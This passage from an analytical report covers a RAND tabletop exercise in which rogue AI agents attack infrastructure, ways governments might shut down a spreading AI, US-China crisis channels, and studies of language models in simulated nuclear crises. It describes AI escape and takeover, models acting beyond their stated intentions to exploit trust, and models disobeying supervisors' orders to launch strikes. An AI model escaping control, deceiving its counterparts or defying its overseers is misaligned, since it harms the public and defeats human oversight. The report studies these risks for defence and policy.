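People also disagreed about what "acting alone" meant. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that humans had switched off the safeguards and that the models had followed instructions. In a dispute between two companies, this is an argument about responsibility, but if the two sides were hostile governments, it could determine whether leaders treated the intrusion as an accident or an act of war.

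### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people made these judgments in a simulated crisis. RAND researchers ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months in 2025, with different players each time.

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials on the US National Security Council, and had to recommend a response to the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

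Of the fifty participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, a massive cyber attack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

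By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

RAND's scenario opens with a cyber attack because Smith and colleagues wanted to study AI-enabled cyber attacks and the loss of control over an AI together. They also reasoned that a rogue AGI would act through computer systems, at least initially. The players had to accept that premise, so the exercise is not evidence that a real conflict would begin this way.

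The exercise is better evidence of how officials might react to such an attack, though fifty people in two-hour sessions are a small sample. The script also set the week's wait for an answer, whereas Polish investigators needed more than three months just to work out how hackers had entered one small heating plant.

### Responses that exclude one another

In every run, the players discussed who was behind the attack, and China was their main concern. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

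The players saw that the United States could not do all this at once. Beijing would probably see a rapid military build-up near Taiwan as preparation for war, and would be unlikely to open its networks to American engineers during the build-up. Telling China which American systems were failing would also be reckless if China had attacked them.

Suppose a president must either mobilize against China or cooperate with it, and mobilizing against an innocent China would be four times as harmful as cooperating with a guilty one. The president should then mobilize only if the chance that China is guilty is above 80 percent. At exactly 80 percent, the two choices have the same expected harm, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for mobilizing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for cooperating.

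If retaliating against an innocent country were as harmful as failing to retaliate against a guilty one, the threshold for retaliating would be a 50 percent likelihood of guilt. Two advisers could agree that China was 65 percent likely to be guilty and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagreed about how harmful each mistake would be.

Fear of another attack made the players more aggressive. They said uncertainty about what was coming would push them toward stronger responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. Uncertainty is greatest in the first hours after an attack, so leaders may be most inclined to use force then.

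The players also identified "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever was to blame. They would strengthen cyber defenses around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

These steps threaten no other country, but they could harm a misaligned AI. It might lose some of the computers it was running on before anyone had accused it, even if people suspected someone else.

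The government might struggle to carry out even these steps. Players in all four runs doubted that it could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of which are foreign. The players also did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from the government's standard list of critical sectors.

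### Blaming the wrong attacker, or finding the right one

If states blamed each other for an AI's attack and fought, they would grow weaker and nobody would be looking for the AI. Chinese hackers are already inside American networks, which makes the United States more likely to blame China by mistake. Investigators searching those networks after a blackout might well find the hackers, and officials under pressure could treat their presence as proof that China caused it.

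Other countries might also exploit the confusion. The players worried about this and asked for ways to deter "opportunistic aggression" while the United States dealt with the attack. A government that moved troops then, even for defense, could look like the culprit.

RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* concludes that the scenarios it considers are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. This is a good reason to expect restraint after a single blackout, but a weaker one if a third party keeps attacking while the leaders talk, since each new attack could look like a broken promise.

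If investigators identified the AI, the attack could unite governments that normally distrust each other. In the second turn, players in all four runs considered international cooperation, including with China, vital, and all wanted to attack the AI. To cooperate, governments would only have to agree that the AI was more dangerous to them than their rivals were.

The pattern of the attack would affect which of these happened. In RAND's scenario many countries suffer at once, so it is harder to believe that any one of them is responsible. If an AI harmed only one country, that country's rival would look guilty, but the rival would have working networks and a strong motive to help prove its innocence.

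An AI therefore seems most likely to escape blame when two governments already expect to fight each other. They can wait months for an investigation in calm times, but in an acute crisis they may act first and learn the truth only after damaging the forces and networks they need against the AI.

### Ways to shut an AI down

Once governments had identified the AI, they would have to stop it. The simplest method is to disconnect the data center where it runs, which would do little harm beyond cutting off services to the data center's customers. The players in RAND's exercise were ready to take this step before they knew who had attacked.

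Shutting down the AI works best when it is confined to a few known sites. If it has hidden 100 copies and investigators have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, they would find 95 on average, but the chance of finding all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The surviving copies might have little computing power, so shutting down most of them could still give governments more time to respond.

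Officials could also cut the electricity. This is fairly easy for one site, but backup generators might run for two days, and a data center with its own gas plant would hardly be affected. Officials would need the owner's cooperation or have to send police to the building.

Governments that did not know which buildings held the AI might have to black out a whole region. At about $6 of damage per person-hour, the rate implied by GovAI's estimate for a large blackout, cutting off 10 million people for three days would cost about $4.3 billion. Patients who depend on electrical equipment would be in as much danger as in any other blackout. During a war with an AI, people could easily assume that the AI had caused the blackout when their own government had.

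*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and leaves out local ones such as cutting power to data centers.

One is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers several ways to attempt this:

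- The largest network operators could stop directing traffic to one another. But the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- Officials could switch off the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical option. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
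- Crews could physically disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry the traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables, besides private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks this would slow traffic without stopping it.

Shutting down the internet would harm hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services. It would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete the remaining copies without using the internet.

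The second measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly protected.

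The pulses might therefore wreck the public grid while leaving many of the AI's computers working. The pulses would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that using them may not be viable, and that if officials knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

The third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI and remove it. The hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computers. But a hunter independent enough to win might also escape human control.

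Vermeer thinks these tools are highly speculative but relatively more likely to work than the other two measures. They would need advanced hacking ability, which has become more realistic since the paper appeared, as the newest models have broken into a well-defended test network without help. Keeping such a tool under control is still an unsolved problem.

Vermeer concludes that governments have no reliable way to defeat a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so they should prevent one from spreading and plan with other countries in advance. The threat of shutdown is therefore strongest against an AI that still depends on a few data centers.

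### American emergency plans

The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) covers how federal, state and private organizations would work together in a major incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes the plan as a flexible structure rather than step-by-step instructions.

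The US government grades cyber incidents from zero (white) to five (black). SecurityWeek reports that an incident at level three or above counts as significant and triggers a national response. Level five means an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives.

The grades depend on harm, so officials can use them before they know who attacked. But they can understate an incident's importance. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examines three incidents and finds that two never met the threshold for "significant" despite nationwide effects. Coordination suffered as a result. A series of medium-sized failures, like those of November 2026, might be handled one at a time even if they had a common cause.

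The evidence could also disappear quickly. CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyber attack could bring confusion, communication problems and the loss of digital evidence, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site summarizing a Newsweek report. Crews trying to restore power will want to wipe and restart damaged computers that investigators will want to preserve.

In a national emergency, U.S. federal agencies would coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, this arrangement has a gap because CISA acts as national coordinator but has no clear power to direct other agencies. Private companies own most critical infrastructure and have to cooperate with the government only under certain regulations, contracts and emergency powers.

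CSIS recommends a physical operations center where the agencies can work side by side, because a large attack could disrupt their communications. This would address a worry some of RAND's players had about keeping in touch with companies and allies.

After the November outages, the White House said it would reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The administration also replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

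Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that senators questioned the nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. CISA may have more staff in 2027, but it is unclear whether it will have more authority.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Players in every run of the exercise wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before a crisis. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create something similar. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the agreement.

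The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a notification system to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before. Officials were worried about cyber attacks, biological misuse of AI, failures of autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. When they announced the channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

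Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he expects that an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be one trigger for notifying the other government. Each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

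A channel between rival governments would be most useful if an AI escaped and its owner was willing to admit it, as OpenAI did in July. A government could warn its rival before the damage became obvious and say which systems to disconnect. The warning would be embarrassing and might reveal how advanced the government's AI was, but that would be better than being blamed for an attack.

The channel would help less if both governments denied involvement, because a guilty government would also deny it. For the United States to believe a denial, China would have to hand over evidence, such as records from its own damaged networks, and American investigators would have to trust that nobody had altered it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but says its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

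Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before they need to. Technical staff on each side would then learn what the other's reports normally look like, which would make a false one easier to spot.

The line between Washington and Beijing would also have to keep working. In one run of RAND's exercise, players pointed out that the rogue AI in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An American official who received a denial would then need a way to check that Beijing had sent it.

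## What AI models choose in simulated crises

In RAND's exercise, people responded to an AI's attack. Other researchers have put language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, in charge of simulated governments and recorded what they do in a crisis. These games are the closest we have to direct evidence of how an AI would start a conflict, but the best-known of them did not let the models hack anyone.

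### The King's College London games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

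The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a limited strike on a military target. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

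Newspapers reported that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the study's simulated crises. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for nuclear threats. Both are right, because both sides also made nuclear threats in 95 percent of the games.

The non-nuclear actions include recalling an ambassador, sanctions, border raids, air strikes and general mobilization. None is a cyber operation, so the games cannot show whether a model would have begun with one.

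The simulations provide more evidence about timing. GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon in only one of its six games without a deadline, and lost all four of those against other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it used one every time and won six. This fits the argument that an AI is most likely to strike early when it is losing and running out of time. But the deadline scenarios also had more alarming stories, including one in which whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate." Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

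Claude's play looked more like the covert phase in the takeover scenarios. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, where nuclear threats begin, its actions went beyond its announcements 70 percent of the time. Payne sees this as building trust in order to exploit it.

The scoring encouraged the models to escalate and discouraged them from conceding. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so a concession automatically lost territory. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models feared for their reputations. The scoring rule seems a simpler explanation for much of this behavior.

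### One decision at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions instead of giving them a game to win. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

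GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and much of the difference between their results comes from counting by game instead of by decision. An average game at King's lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). The scoring, the stakes and a hostile opponent could account for the rest of the difference.

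Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A single run of a game is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do first.

This menu had no cyber attack either, but Jensen and colleagues checked whether models would choose something outside it by repeating a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose that option in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all the topics tested, models that wrote their own answer mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This is slight evidence that the lack of a cyber option was not why they rejected the listed ones.

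### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on individual actions. The models made much the same choices whether the researchers described the simulated team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

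Newer models also choose differently from people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same briefings and options that American students had received in four simulations, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 percent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, even though they explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. Solopova and colleagues rated choices by severity, so their results do not separate hacking from other hostile acts.

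A model that attacked a power grid would also have to be willing to harm civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 military simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA did so 3.47 times per simulation on average and Gemini 0.90 times. If the simulations had offered the grid as a target, moral objections would probably not have stopped these models from attacking it, but the figures do not show that they would have attacked it first.

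### A menu with a cyber attack on it

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days in each game. Each copy could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, which included "Execute cyber attack on critical infrastructure". They tested five models from 2023 in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination.

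The researchers classed the cyber attack as non-violent escalation, along with five other actions, including trade restrictions, public criticism and sending a surveillance drone. The table gives the share of all actions in the games that started peacefully. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

| Model | Non-violent escalation, including cyber attacks | Violent escalation without nuclear weapons | Nuclear attack |
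|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The first column combines cyber attacks with five other actions, so it gives only an upper limit for cyber attacks. Cyber attacks on infrastructure made up less than 12 percent of each model's actions, and less than 5 percent for three of the five models. Rivera and colleagues chart how often the models chose each action but do not report whether cyber attacks came before physical force.

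Some of the order can be inferred from the totals. GPT-4 used no physical force in the peaceful games, so any cyber attack it made there was not the start of a shooting war. In the games that began with a cyber incident, Llama-2-Chat averaged 10.5 violent actions and only 6.3 non-violent escalations of all kinds, so it clearly did not hack before each use of force.

The simulation also gave models little reason to start with a cyber attack. A cyber attack reduced the victim's cybersecurity, resources and political stability but not its military capacity, so it could not clear the way for an invasion, which is what cyber operations did best in the wars since 2022. The researchers did not show the models these effects in advance, but the models received the changes in each country's figures every day.

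In the cyber-incident scenario, based on Chinese intrusions at American bases on Guam, one country had apparently planted malware in another's military facilities, so far only to spy. Average escalation was higher than in the games that began peacefully for two models and lower for three, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. In these games, at least, discovering an intrusion did not reliably lead to fighting.

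### Whether a game predicts an AI's own choices

All these models were playing governments. A misaligned AI would worry about being shut down, its electricity supply and rival AIs, which a president would not. The assigned role clearly affects what models choose. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. A quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

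Rivera and colleagues came a little closer to giving models a stake of their own. In one variation, they warned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 that a nuclear strike on their country would shut them down permanently. Average escalation did not change significantly for any of the three. The models may have had no preference against being shut down, or they may have treated the warning as part of the story.

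A misaligned AI would also have to disobey orders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that some of 12 newer models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes in simulations, and that better reasoning did not reduce such behavior. Of these results, this is the most worrying for anyone concerned about loss of control, although it concerns nuclear weapons, not power grids.

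Another objection is that no government would give an AI this much authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would never hand over a decision as important as using nuclear weapons. It cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues agree that models should not make such decisions, but reply that models may still shape the advice and options that leaders see. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a government might well let AI agents choose targets on a network faster than any official could follow, and it does not apply to an AI that acts without permission.

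### Imitation, wording and newer models

The models may also be copying what they have read. Rivera and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than how they de-escalate, and that models trained on this work picked up the bias. The clearest sign of copying came from GPT-4-Base, which gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its private reasoning for a turn, then proposed peace talks.

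Payne expected critics to say that the Cold War setting had primed the models, and gives three replies. The first is that some history is useful, because a crisis with no precedent would test something less relevant to policy. The second is that each model played both countries and kept its own style. The third is that the three models behaved very differently with the same background, which would be odd if the background were driving their behavior. The last two replies show that the setting did not dictate every move, but the models might still have used nuclear weapons less often in a different setting.

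Many published stories about AI wars begin with a hacked power grid, so a model playing a hostile AI might cause a blackout in imitation of them. Its choice would then be weak evidence that a blackout was a good move. But a real AI trained on the same stories might have the same habit, so the simulated choice could still help predict what a real AI would do.

The language and framing of a prompt also affect what models choose. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same fictional crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but took part when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues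 tried seven changes to their instructions and found no significant effect on average escalation, though removing the countries' goals made GPT-3.5 less violent. Their results may be more robust than critics assume, but they did not test other languages.

Newer models could behave differently again. None of these studies covers the Astra models that solved AISI's hardest test network. For the 2023 models, a cyber attack was only an option on a list. A model that can break into a defended network may better predict what an attack would achieve, and might choose one more or less often as a result.

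### An experiment on the first move

Researchers could start by going through every game in the records that Rivera and colleagues have published, finding each country's first cyber attack and first use of force against the same opponent, and counting how often the cyber attack came first. This would take little work, but the results would describe old models in a game where hacking did not help an army.

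A better experiment would list spying, pre-positioning, attacks on public electricity, attacks on military networks, sabotage of a rival's data centers and several levels of physical force as separate actions. It would need only the names of these actions, not working tools. In the simulation, a cyber attack would disable its target for hours or days and help only if something followed it, and the victim would not know at once who was responsible. The researchers would record the first hostile act, the first damage and the first event that the other side noticed.

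Simulations should have the same models play three roles: a government about to invade a neighbor, a government losing the race to AGI, and an AI that runs on its opponent's power grid. A model that attacked the grid as the invader but not as the AI would be responding to its situation, while one that caused a blackout in all three roles would probably be repeating a familiar story. Human experts should play the same roles, because choices that look alarming in a model may be normal for people under the same rules.

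The experiment would need many more games than Payne's 21. If about half the games opened with a cyber attack, the margin of error with 21 games would be roughly 21 percentage points. A hundred games for each model and part would cut that to about 10. Running that many is practical, because *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games of a crisis over Greenland, in which eight models each played all six parties.
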